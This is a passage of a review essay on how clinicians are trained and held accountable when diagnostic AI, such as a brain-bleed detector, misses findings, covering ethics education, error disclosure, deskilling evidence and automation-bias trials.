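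Interviews show that physicians are at least aware of the problem. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians worried about their legal position if they disagreed with the AI, and one gave the example of a tool that flags a patient as a suicide risk. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians. One said of prescribing with AI advice that "it's still 100% on me". All ten worried that colleagues would rely on AI without thinking, which could itself be negligent. Three were unsure how AI would affect their usual ways of limiting legal risk, and one of them did not know whether recording that they had accepted or rejected its advice would help or hurt them in court.

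That uncertainty could affect the software as well as the diagnosis. *It's still 100% on me* (2026) describes a physician who would give an AI tool no feedback beyond the text already in the medical notes, fearing that anything more might imply legal responsibility for the tool's output. Developers need clinicians' error reports to correct the software, but a physician with this fear may recognise and reject a wrong recommendation without reporting it.

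## How medical training teaches doctors to answer for their decisions

Fear of a lawsuit can lead a physician to avoid errors, but also to hide them. Medical training aims to produce doctors who explain their decisions even when nobody compels them to and nobody else would have noticed a mistake. Medical schools and hospitals try to do this through methods such as oaths, ethics classes and supervised practice. Researchers have mostly measured what trainees know afterwards or say they would do, and seldom what they do with patients.

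### Oaths, codes and ethics classes

An oath turns a doctor's duties into a personal promise before witnesses. *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education* (Hren, Marušić and Marušić, 2011) quotes one in which new physicians swear to act "to the best of my ability and judgment". Pellegrino thought a public promise bound doctors to their patients, and the ceremony makes that promise formal. Codes of conduct set out what the promise requires, and regulators can enforce them. The General Medical Council's code, for example, requires doctors to be open with patients when things go wrong. It is hard to test whether an oath changes doctors' conduct, because a graduating class usually swears it together, leaving no comparison group.

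Ethics classes give students practice in justifying a decision. In a typical session, students discuss a case in a small group, say what they think the doctor should do, and challenge each other's reasons. Some courses add role-play with actors as patients.

These classes usually improve the outcomes researchers measure soon afterwards. In *Effectiveness of medical ethics education*, Moreira, Teixeira and colleagues (2021) reviewed 26 studies of students, trainees and senior doctors. Nineteen reported an improvement, four found none and three had mixed results. Only 11 studies had a control group, and only five described random assignment. Eight tested participants again months or years later, and the benefit had clearly lasted in four. Moreira and colleagues call the evidence weak and could not tell whether lectures, case discussions or role-play worked best.

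The review offers only weak evidence that classes change knowledge more easily than conduct. All four studies that found no improvement had measured attitudes or behaviour, but so had 18 of the 26 studies overall. If the four had been distributed at random among the 26, all of them would have fallen in that group about one time in five, so the pattern may be due to chance. The review also counts attitudes and behaviour as a single outcome, and most of the studies relied on questionnaires, where agreeing with a statement about honesty shows a trainee's attitude but not whether the trainee acts honestly.

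The wider literature on healthcare ethics education also rarely covers conduct. In *The emerging trends of healthcare professions' ethics education in recent 10 years*, Yin, Wei and Zheng (2026) sorted 145 publications by topic and placed only three under moral behaviour.

### Moral reasoning during medical school

Other researchers have tested whether students reason better about moral problems as they go through medical school. Hren and colleagues in Zagreb used a version of the Defining Issues Test, as did Murrell (2014) in *The failure of medical education to develop moral reasoning in medical students*. The test describes moral dilemmas and gives higher scores to people who rely on general principles instead of self-interest or existing rules.

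*Moral competency of students at a german medical school* (Nadolny, Bruns and colleagues, 2024) and *Exploring moral competence regression* (Zielina, Škoda and colleagues, 2024) used the Moral Competence Test. Students rate arguments for and against a decision, such as a doctor's decision to give a dying woman the lethal dose of morphine she has asked for. They score well if they judge the arguments by their moral quality. Both tests run from 0 to 100, but their scores are not comparable.

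| Study | Students compared | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Hren and colleagues | Same 75 students, second year and fourth year | 34.7, then 34.8 |
| Hren and colleagues | Same 61 students, second year and third year | 35.2, then 37.6 |
| Murrell | Different students, earlier years and final year | 41.5 and 45.1 |
| Nadolny and colleagues | One cohort before and after a year with most of its ethics teaching | 29.8, then 27.8 |
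| Nadolny and colleagues | A younger cohort over the same year, without that teaching | 34.7, then 33.4 |
| Zielina and colleagues | Different students, first year and fifth year | 29.4 and 21.9 |
| Zielina and colleagues | First-years before and after an ethics course | 28.6, then 27.2 |

Nothing in the table suggests that ethics teaching raises these scores. The German students who had the ethics module did no better over the year than the younger cohort without it. The Czech course used several teaching methods over ten class periods, and the small drop in scores that followed could be due to chance.

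The evidence that medical school makes moral reasoning worse is less convincing than some papers' titles imply. Hren and colleagues claim to have shown that clinical teaching causes a decline, but the average scores of the students they tested twice did not fall. They also ran the second test in the autumn, when even the fourth-years had only just begun full-time clinical courses. Students who had relied most on principles in the first test did score lower in the second, while the others scored higher. That would happen even if nobody's reasoning had changed, because people who score unusually high or low on one test tend to score closer to their usual level on the next.

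The large Czech difference is between separate groups of students, who may have differed from the start. Comparisons with students in other subjects give more reason for concern. Murrell cites an older study that followed students over time and found that medical students' scores fell by about 1% while other university students' scores rose by about 5.4%. *Assessing moral competence in medical and psychology students* reports that the two groups scored about the same in their first year, but psychology students scored higher in the final year. Medical students' reasoning therefore probably stagnates while other students' reasoning improves.

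Even a clear fall in these scores would be weak evidence about accountability, because someone who is good at rating arguments about morphine may still not tell a family that she missed a bleed.

### Telling patients about errors

Many doctors believe in telling patients about errors but don't do it. *Ethics education for pediatric residents* describes a study of 118 residents (doctors in specialist training). Most had been involved in an error and supported reporting errors to the hospital, but only 36% had told a family about a serious one. Some of the others may have had no serious error to disclose. The review also reports that residents were much more likely to disclose an error when the child's parents could already see that something had gone wrong. A family can't see that software and a radiologist have both overlooked a bleed, so doctors seem least likely to disclose this kind of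 error.

Senior doctors show a similar gap. *The right to be informed and fear of disclosure* reports interviews with medical directors at an Italian cancer centre. All recognised the importance of disclosure, but half had never told a patient about an error. Doctors may also misjudge their own openness. In *The intention to disclose medical errors among doctors in a referral hospital*, half of 276 Malaysian doctors thought they disclosed errors to patients, but only 10% met the researchers' definition of disclosure in their answers about four invented cases. The definition must have been strict, since about half said they would tell a patient about an insulin overdose.

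Training in disclosing errors usually consists of rehearsal. *Improving disclosure of medical error through educational program as a first step* describes a Korean course in which an actor plays a patient who has received a drug despite a history of drug allergy. A student explains the mistake, then gets feedback from the actor and the teachers. Only ten of the 79 medical students played the doctor, while the rest watched and joined the discussion. In *Medical Error Disclosure*, Dougherty, Fornari and colleagues (2024) made disclosure part of a practical examination in which teachers watch each student and complete a checklist.

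A randomised trial shows that practice with feedback makes residents slightly better at disclosing errors. In *Crowdsourced Feedback to Improve Resident Physician Error Disclosure Skills* (White, King and colleagues, 2024), residents at seven American medical centres watched videos of actors playing patients and relatives, and recorded what they would say to them. One case was a delayed diagnosis of breast cancer. Members of the public rated each recording from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) for qualities such as honesty, apology and accountability. All the residents attended the same lectures, but only half received their ratings, advice from the raters and examples of good answers before a second round of cases.

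In the second round, residents with feedback scored 3.26 on average, compared with 3.14 for those without it. The gain was larger, 0.24 points, among residents who had never taken part in a real disclosure. Only 28 of the 51 residents with surviving survey data said they had looked at their feedback, so the trial may understate the benefit of feedback. However, 43 of the 146 residents who started did not finish, and those with higher initial scores were more likely to return, so the result may not apply to the weakest communicators.

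The trial measured skill, which matters only if a doctor decides to have the conversation. *Using Immersive Simulation to Engage Pediatric Residents in Difficult Conversations* provides a little evidence about whether doctors do. In the three months after a workshop, nine residents, a third of the participants, were involved in disclosing a real safety event, and four of them spoke to the patient or family themselves. All nine said the workshop had helped. These are the residents' own reports, and they don't show how many would have spoken up without the workshop.

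### Explaining errors to colleagues

At a morbidity and mortality conference, a doctor presents a case in which a patient died or was harmed. The doctor explains what the team knew at each point and why it acted as it did. Colleagues ask why nobody ordered another test or called for help, and the group discusses what to change. Trainees learn that they will have to defend their decisions to colleagues who know the work well enough to recognize a weak explanation.

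*Recognition of medical error* recommends these conferences, along with checklists and alerts, to improve safety, but that recommendation doesn't show how well they work. The conferences also teach doctors to answer to other doctors, not to patients, so a department could examine every death rigorously and still tell families very little. If AI had contributed to a missed bleed, the meeting would also need a record of what the software had displayed. Staff at the West Midlands trust worried that their incident investigations would lack such a record.

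Trainees also learn from how their seniors behave. Educators call these informal lessons the hidden curriculum, and they can contradict the official one. In *Residents' perspectives on their training in managing errors in health care*, junior doctors said they had been told to learn from their mistakes but found that talking about errors seemed taboo in some departments. They knew the legal rules and how to file a report, but felt unprepared when they or a colleague made an error.

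Several researchers blame the hidden curriculum for students' stagnant moral reasoning. Students on the wards are at the bottom of a hierarchy, and Murrell describes the theory that they feel pressure to conform to what they see there. This explanation is plausible, but the studies in the table tested students' reasoning and did not measure how seniors behaved.

Senior doctors can deliberately teach by example. *Medical Error* describes a curriculum in which senior doctors tell residents about their own errors. Before the curriculum, eight of 22 residents said they reached out to others after an error, and afterwards 13 of 15 said they did. The residents who did not answer the second survey may have been the least enthusiastic, but such a large change is encouraging. A radiologist could teach a similar lesson by telling trainees about a bleed she missed because the software had not flagged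 it.

### Honest error and recklessness

Critics object that this training teaches doctors to look for the cause of an error in themselves. Doctors swear an oath as individuals and practice apologizing in the first person. If the cause was an impossible workload or a badly tested detector, a radiologist's sincere apology may leave it hidden and the next patient in the same danger.

Nine residents in the storytelling curriculum said in each of two surveys that they felt bad about themselves after an error. Their share rose from 41% to 60% only because fewer residents answered the second survey, so the rise isn't evidence of the problem. Training does cover systems to some extent. Sand and colleagues reproduce a list of ten tasks that trainee radiologists must master, including identifying system failures, but they complain that the list deals only with failures in how people work together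 and not with faults in technology.

The usual reply to this criticism is "just culture", an idea health care borrowed from aviation and other dangerous industries. A hospital that adopts it judges staff by what they did rather than by how bad the outcome was, and distinguishes between honest error, risky habits, and recklessness.

Suppose a radiologist carefully reads a scan that the AI did not flag and misses a faint bleed. This is an honest error, so the hospital should support her and look for ways to make such bleeds easier to find. If she misses it because she has gradually begun to skim unflagged scans, she has developed a risky habit. The hospital should correct the habit and ask what encouraged it. If she signs the report without opening the scan, she has been reckless and deserves discipline.

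Diagnostic AI makes the risky habit especially likely. In the stroke example, only about one unflagged scan in 180 contains a bleed, so a radiologist who skims these scans will rarely miss one and may come to think that skimming is safe. A hospital can judge how much she is at fault by asking whether other competent radiologists in the department also skim. If most of them do, disciplining only the radiologist whose patient died will not protect future patients.

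Just culture depends on a fair judge, and the hospital may not be one. Managers who set the workload have an interest in calling the radiologist reckless. They could also blame "the system" without naming anyone who has to fix it. Just culture is also an internal policy, so it can't stop a family from suing or a medical board from investigating. It doesn't excuse anyone from explaining what happened, and a radiologist may find it easier to give the family an honest account if she doesn't expect punishment.

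### Earning independence task by task

Trainees learn to answer for their work mainly by doing more and more of it while a senior remains responsible for the patient. Many training programmes organise this around entrustable professional activities, which are tasks that a trainee may perform unsupervised after showing sufficient competence, usually on several occasions. Interpreting a scan is one such task, and explaining the result is another. Sand and colleagues describe five levels of supervision:

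1. The trainee watches but does not perform the task.
2. The trainee performs it while a supervisor is present and ready to step in.
3. The trainee performs it alone, and a supervisor comes quickly if the trainee asks.
4. The supervisor is at a distance or checks the work afterwards.
5. The trainee supervises more junior colleagues.

A trainee can need different levels of supervision for different tasks. She might report chest X-rays alone and have them checked later, but still need a senior beside her for a difficult brain scan. To work with less supervision, she has to show that she can do the task, knows her limits and knows when to ask for help. The case for graded supervision is mainly practical, because a trial that left beginners unsupervised would endanger patients. Graded supervision gives trainees responsibility in steps small enough for a senior to catch their mistakes.

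### Whether AI is like a trainee

Some people argue that a clinician can answer for an AI the way a senior doctor answers for a trainee. The comparison has some merit, because seniors already answer for work done by other people, whose thoughts they cannot inspect. Trainees and software can also be about equally accurate. In the Stockholm data, the first readers, who were mostly trainees, found about 86% of the bleeds, which is within the range of the three AI systems.

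The comparison becomes weaker after an error. A senior doctor can ask a trainee why he reported a scan as clear. If he does not know what a thin layer of blood along the inside of the skull looks like, she has found the cause of that miss and probably of several others. She cannot question a bleed detector in this way. A language model can produce reasons, but they may not reflect how it reached its answer.

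The third level of supervision also depends on the trainee asking for help when something looks strange, but the detector gave no warning on the unfamiliar scanner.

A good trainee who learns of a missed bleed will look for that kind of bleed the next day, whereas a detector with fixed settings will keep missing it until the developer releases an update. The update may also make the detector worse at something else, so a hospital should not assume that the new version can safely operate as independently as the old one.

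A trainee can also share the blame. If he ignored an instruction or lied about having checked the scan, much of the fault is his. Software cannot deserve blame, so treating it strictly like a trainee would shift its share to the senior doctor, making her a "liability sink" who is held responsible for faults that are not hers.

The number of cases creates a further difficulty. A senior can keep an eye on a trainee by rechecking some of his work, but spot checks reveal little when errors are rare. If a share *f* of unflagged scans contains a missed bleed and a senior rechecks *n* of them at random, then

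$$\text{chance of finding at least one miss} = 1-(1-f)^n$$

At the detector's false omission rate of 0.55%, a radiologist who rechecks 100 scans it has cleared has a 42% chance of finding even one miss. She would have to recheck about 540 for a 95% chance, assuming she recognises every bleed she sees. Spot checks on an equally accurate trainee would have the same weakness, but a senior doctor could make up for it by questioning him, and he would read far fewer scans than the software. The software might process a million scans a year across 500 hospitals. No senior doctor could supervise that work case by case, and a radiologist at one hospital would see only a tiny part of it.

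The comparison also proves less than its supporters want, because seniors do not deserve blame for every mistake a trainee makes. A senior is at fault if she gave the trainee too much independence, ignored signs of trouble or could not be reached. It is fair to hold her responsible for those decisions because she has watched the trainee work and can restrict what he does. A radiologist who arrives for a shift and finds the detector already installed usually has not watched it work and cannot restrict what it does.

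The comparison with medical training holds only for the practice of granting independence one task at a time, based on observed results, and withdrawing it if the results get worse. Whoever decides how much independence the software gets, usually the hospital or a head of department, should answer for that decision. The radiologist should answer for her own reading and for how she used the software's output.

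*Meaningful Responsibilisation*, a 2026 conference abstract, sets two conditions for holding physicians responsible for AI, expertise and professional role, and warns that medical staff could otherwise become scapegoats. A radiologist who signs a report has the professional role, but she lacks the relevant expertise if nobody has told her how often the AI detector misses bleeds on her own hospital's scans.

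## Training clinicians to supervise diagnostic AI

It is fair to blame a radiologist for a bleed that she and an AI detector both missed only if she can read the scan without the detector, knows how far to trust its output on her own hospital's patients, and can recognise signs that it has gone wrong. Radiology training has always taught people to read scans, and Sand and colleagues list six further competences that they want it to teach doctors who work with AI.

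### What the radiologist must be able to do

Physicians should know which outputs are plausible for a given input. Sand and colleagues give the deliberately absurd example of software that suggests prostate cancer from a brain scan, but a bleed detector's errors are less obvious. The radiologist needs to know what it tends to flag wrongly, such as harmless calcium deposits, and roughly how often it flags a scan. With the error rates in the stroke example, it would flag about nine scans in 100, so 15 flags in a shift of 40 scans would suggest a fault. This knowledge doesn't help with a missed bleed, because the absence of a flag is always a plausible output.

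For unflagged scans, understanding the software's data and task helps more. The radiologist should know which scanners produced the training images, and that a bleed detector detects only blood, so an unflagged scan may still show a tumour. Sand and colleagues also want physicians to tell patients how accurate the software was in tests and how uncertain its accuracy is in practice. A stroke patient who has slurred speech and needs a treatment decision within minutes can hardly discuss error rates, but the team deciding whether to give the drug can use them.

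A radiologist would find it harder to notice her own loss of skill. Suppose she reads 2,000 scans containing 100 bleeds, and the software flags 90 of them. The ten it misses are no harder to see than the rest. If she finds 86% of bleeds unaided, about the same as the first readers in Stockholm, she would miss one or two of those ten. If years of relying on flags reduced her unaided rate to 70%, she would miss three. Nobody would notice so small a difference among 2,000 scans, especially as the flags would still draw her attention to the other 90 bleeds.

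Clinicians may not be able to tell by introspection whether their skill has declined. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students assessed cases before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, and both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did. They could apparently tell that AI had changed their answers, but not whether the changes were improvements. A clinician who wants to know whether her skill has declined therefore needs to test herself without AI.

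Sand and colleagues' list also includes watching for a decline in the software's accuracy. Among 20 bleeds, a detector with 90% sensitivity misses five or more only about 4% of the time, while one with 60% sensitivity, as on the unfamiliar scanner, misses that many about 95% of the time. A hospital that scans 2,000 patients a year sees 20 bleeds in about ten weeks. If it compared the software's flags with the radiologists' final reports and investigated after five misses, it would probably discover the fault in that time, provided the radiologists found the bleeds that the software missed. But if ten radiologists shared the work, each would see only about two bleeds. A radiologist can learn to report every miss she notices, but it would be unfair to blame her for not seeing a trend in two cases.

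Clinicians need these competences in addition to the ability to read a scan. Saurabh Jha and Eric Topol suggested in 2016 that radiologists and pathologists could become "information specialists" who leave the interpretation of scans to machines. Sand and colleagues object that clinicians who supervise the software must still be able to assess the images, which is plainly right in the stroke case.

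### What professional bodies teach and require

In November 2025, the AMA's delegates adopted a policy that commits the association to developing and distributing model learning objectives and "curricular toolkits" on AI. According to the resolution behind the policy, as reported in *Highlights from the 2025 AMA Interim Meeting* (O'Reilly, 2025), trainees already use AI and want formal training in ethics, bias, evaluation and safe use in daily work. The policy doesn't require medical schools to use the AMA's materials. Accrediting bodies set the requirements for medical schools and residency programmes in the United States, while the General Medical Council sets standards for medical schools and specialist training in the UK.

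Specialist societies have begun to produce more detailed guidance. A handout from the American Academy of Allergy, Asthma and Immunology for those who train doctors in the specialty lists automation bias and the erosion of skills as risks of using AI (AAAAI, 2026). The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum on using AI safely. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports that the curriculum also covers aversion to algorithms, which can lead clinicians to reject good advice.

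From August 2028, the EU's AI Act will require hospitals to have trained people oversee AI, but it doesn't prescribe a course. Radiology programmes may need to do more to prepare trainees for this role. Sand and colleagues observed in 2021 that the list of tasks trainee radiologists must master did not include explaining how an MRI scanner produces an image, although critics often demand that kind of understanding for AI.

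### Questioning a trainee who has used AI

Much of a doctor's training takes place in short conversations in which a trainee presents a patient and a senior asks questions. If the trainee has consulted a chatbot, the senior can't easily tell whether the reasoning is the trainee's or the chatbot's. In *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) propose a method for these conversations called DEFT-AI, which stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and AI recommendation.

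Suppose an elderly man has had a headache for two weeks and is now confused. A trainee has asked a chatbot, which put a urinary infection first. Following the steps as Hill, in *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, sets them out, the conversation might go like this:

1. **Diagnosis.** The senior asks the trainee to think aloud and to say what he typed into the chatbot. It turns out that he left out a fall three weeks earlier.
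2. **Evidence.** She asks what supports an infection and what counts against it, and whether he read the sources the chatbot cited. The patient has no fever and a normal urine test.
3. **Feedback.** The trainee considers where his own reasoning differed from the chatbot's and which was better. He had wondered about a bleed but dropped the idea when it was not on the list.
4. **Teaching.** The senior explains that blood can collect slowly inside the skull after a fall and cause confusion weeks later. She adds that a chatbot can't take account of a fall that nobody mentioned.
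5. **AI recommendation.** They agree how he should use the chatbot next time, for example by checking that he has entered the whole history.

Medical Brief reports that the senior should also ask, "How do you think the AI got there?" Nobody can answer this fully for a large language model, but the question is still useful because it makes the trainee consider what information the chatbot had and lacked.

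The review also distinguishes "centaur" use of AI, in which the clinician does some parts of a task and the software does others, from "cyborg" use, in which the clinician uses the software throughout the task. A trainee and a senior clinician can choose between them based on the task and its risks.

The method depends on seniors who know enough about AI to ask good questions, but many trainees will have used it more than their teachers. UCSF's *Latest Publications on AI in Medical Education* (2025) says teachers will need to learn alongside their trainees. Hill warns that residents will use AI "badly — and privately" if seniors don't show them how to use it.

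Abdulnour and colleagues based the method on a review of more than 70 earlier publications, but that review can't show that trainees taught this way catch more errors. The method also suits chatbots better than bleed detectors. A trainee and a senior can discuss a surprising suggestion from a chatbot, but they have no particular reason to stop at a scan the detector didn't flag. The senior would have to choose some unflagged scans and ask the trainee to justify calling them clear.

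### Wrong advice to physicians with AI training

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested how well physicians trained in AI coped with wrong advice. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. According to DecenTrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), the training had to include hands-on practice in prompting and evaluation.

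Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the advice on three cases. Three reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which advice each physician had received.

Physicians with unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average.

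So the training did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice. It may still have made them less vulnerable, but the trial can't show this because every participant had taken the course. To measure the protection that training gives, researchers would need trained and untrained physicians, some with sound advice and others with flawed advice:

$$\text{protection from training} = (U_s - U_f) - (T_s - T_f)$$

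Here *U* and *T* are the average scores of untrained and trained physicians, and the subscripts *s* and *f* stand for sound and flawed advice. The trial measured only *T<sub>s</sub>* − *T<sub>f</sub>*, which was 14 points. The course reduced the loss from flawed advice by 11 points if untrained physicians would have lost 25, but had no effect on it if they would also have lost 14.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so the loss is hard to interpret. An earlier trial by the same researchers, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, included such a group. Among 58 physicians with AI training, those who could use a language model scored 71.4% and those who could not scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points. Access to the model therefore raised scores by about as much as the planted errors may have reduced them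 per altered case in the later trial.

Physicians who spotted every planted error and relied on their own reasoning might have lost just as much, because they would have had no useful advice in those cases. Automation bias probably explains some of the loss, since the two trials may not be directly comparable and other experiments have found clinicians adopting wrong advice, but the 14 points are not a measure of that bias.

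Neither trial compared trained physicians with untrained ones, so the results don't show that training helps physicians benefit from AI. Access to GPT-4 made almost no difference in the earlier trial of 50 physicians, but the unaided physicians in that trial scored 74%, so they had much less room to improve than those in Pakistan.

Showing clinicians how accurate the AI's advice is likely to be may add to what training achieves. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating averaged the judgements of three other types of language model. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that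 saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Planted errors are an easy test of such a rating, because the researchers put them into one model's advice and the other models were unlikely to repeat them. A case that is hard enough to mislead one model without a planted error may mislead the others too, and the light would then be green when the physician most needed a warning.

### Losing a skill

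Clinicians who have learned to doubt AI still need to be able to do the task without it. Medical educators distinguish three ways AI can undermine that skill, and OnlineMedEd defines them in a guide for teachers. Deskilling is losing a skill that a doctor already had. Never-skilling is failing to acquire one because AI always did the task first, and mis-skilling is adopting the AI's errors as one's own reasoning.

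The best-known evidence of deskilling is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). According to Sánchez, the study covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced software for detecting growths. It compared only colonoscopies performed without AI, 795 in the three months before the software arrived and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the endoscopist found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after adjustment for other factors (odds ratio 0.69).

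The study was not randomised, so something other than AI could explain the fall. Sánchez mentions differences between patients, seasonal variation and trends that were already under way. If doctors chose when to use the software, the patients they examined without it after it arrived may also have differed from earlier patients. The confidence interval matches one calculated as if all 1,443 colonoscopies were independent, although only 19 endoscopists performed them. If detection changed much more for some endoscopists than for others, the true uncertainty is greater.

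Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so the rates in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, during the period of AI use | After AI use ended |
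|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% | – |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

The Norwegian study found no lasting loss or gain in skill. The less experienced group's adjusted odds of finding a polyp were almost the same at the end as at the start. Its unadjusted final figure was better, but its patients by then were older and more often had symptoms. Six endoscopists did worse after using AI than before, five did better and two were unchanged.

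Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when their unaided detection fell. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less while the AI was on. An endoscopist who gets used to waiting for a box on the screen might search less when the AI is off, then recover the old habit after working without it for a while.

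However, the Norwegian results don't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. These endoscopists also gained nothing measurable from the software, so they may never have relied on it much. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that detection without AI did not decline in the three years after the software arrived. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve with experience over that time, which could hide a loss.

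### Never acquiring it

A trainee who has always worked with AI may seem competent until the AI fails. The term for this in a 2026 framework in *Nature Medicine* is "false proficiency", according to OnlineMedEd. In the aneurysm experiment by Kim and colleagues, trainees missed almost a third of the aneurysms when they worked without the software. A department that had tested them only with the software would have thought they had nothing left to learn.

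Mis-skilling would be harder to detect. If an AI tool regularly misses thin layers of blood along the inside of the skull, a trainee who uses it to check his readings may learn to regard such scans as normal. A test without AI would show that he misses these bleeds, but not that he learned the error from the tool.

The early evidence from endoscopy is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of endoscopists trained with AI and endoscopists trained conventionally, and found that those trained with AI did better. But the study included only six endoscopists, so one or two talented people could account for the difference. The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists had each performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, so their results are weak evidence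 about people who start with AI.

### Practice without AI

Sand and colleagues recommend that clinicians regularly practice without AI to maintain their skills, even when the software is accurate. There is little evidence that this works, and the Polish study gives some reason to doubt it. The endoscopists in that study still performed many colonoscopies without AI during the months when their detection fell. If the fall was real, simply leaving the software off for some patients did not prevent it.

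Practice might work better if clinicians found out what they had missed. A hospital could keep a set of old scans with confirmed diagnoses. Radiologists would read them without the software, then check their readings against the diagnoses. A set of 40 scans, half of them with bleeds, would contain as many bleeds as 400 ordinary scans. This would be a crude test, because a radiologist who found 17 of the 20 bleeds could have a true detection rate between about 62% and 97%. It would reveal a severe loss of skill, but the hospital would need several rounds of results to detect a decline from 86% to 70%. Sánchez proposes regular checks of clinicians' unaided competence as a safety measure, but accepts that researchers have not yet tested the idea.

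Endoscopists mostly have to practise on patients, and they may miss a growth while doing so. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of patients in whom endoscopists found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. If that benefit holds in routine work, endoscopists would find adenomas in about 14 fewer patients out of every 100 with the software switched off. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists could practise without AI at little risk to patients, since it didn't help them.

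The choice is harder for beginners, because they gain the most from the software but also have the most to learn by working without it. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving trainees priority in using it. A programme could still reserve some sessions for work without AI, with a senior endoscopist watching the screen for anything the trainee misses.

This training takes time, and hospitals often buy AI to save time. A radiologist can ask for sessions without the software, but her managers decide whether to schedule them.

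## How clinician and machine should divide the work

It is fair to hold a radiologist responsible for a missed bleed only if she had a real chance to find it. If the software's marks are on her screen before she starts, nobody can later establish what she would have seen without them. If the software clears the scan alone, she has made no reading to be held responsible for. How the work is divided also affects how many bleeds the hospital finds, because a clinician and an AI system together don't always do better than one of them alone.

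### When a pair beats its better member

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. They measured each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A value of about 0.5 counts as medium. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). In the breakdown given in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the pair did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

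Most of those experiments predated generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems and found the same pattern across 420 papers. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though this may reflect other differences between the experiments. AI agents found and coded the papers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

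Neither analysis is confined to medicine, but clinical studies have found similar results. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, in which AI generally helped clinicians, but clinicians working with AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

A clinician and a machine together can outperform the better of the two only if they make different errors and someone can tell which is right when they disagree. Radiologists and bleed detectors seem to make different errors, since in the prospective study of emergency scans each found the bleeds the other was known to have missed. Whether someone can tell which is right depends on how the hospital organises the reading of scans.

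### AI output from the start, or after a first read

In the simplest arrangement, the radiologist sees the software's marks as soon as the scan opens. This raised readers' sensitivity from 88% to 97%, left their specificity at 79% and cut reading time by about a quarter in the aneurysm experiment by Kim and colleagues. But in *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, both radiologists were slower with AI, taking a median of 122 and 103 seconds per patient instead of 107 and 89. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* found that AI did not make radiologists' scores more consistent.

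The alternative is an independent first read, in which the clinician records a judgement before seeing the AI's output. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial comparing the two orders. Seventy American physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnoses with theirs. One group could use the AI from the start, while the other first answered using ordinary reference sources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

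The group that began with the AI scored 85% and the group that answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group had averaged 75% before seeing the AI's analysis. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that began with the AI did better by 8.9% (P=.026).

These results don't support an independent first read on the basis of average accuracy. However, the AI alone scored 87% in the paper's results section and 90% in its abstract, so physicians could score well by deferring to it. The researchers planted no errors, and the reported scores don't show which order works better when the AI is wrong.

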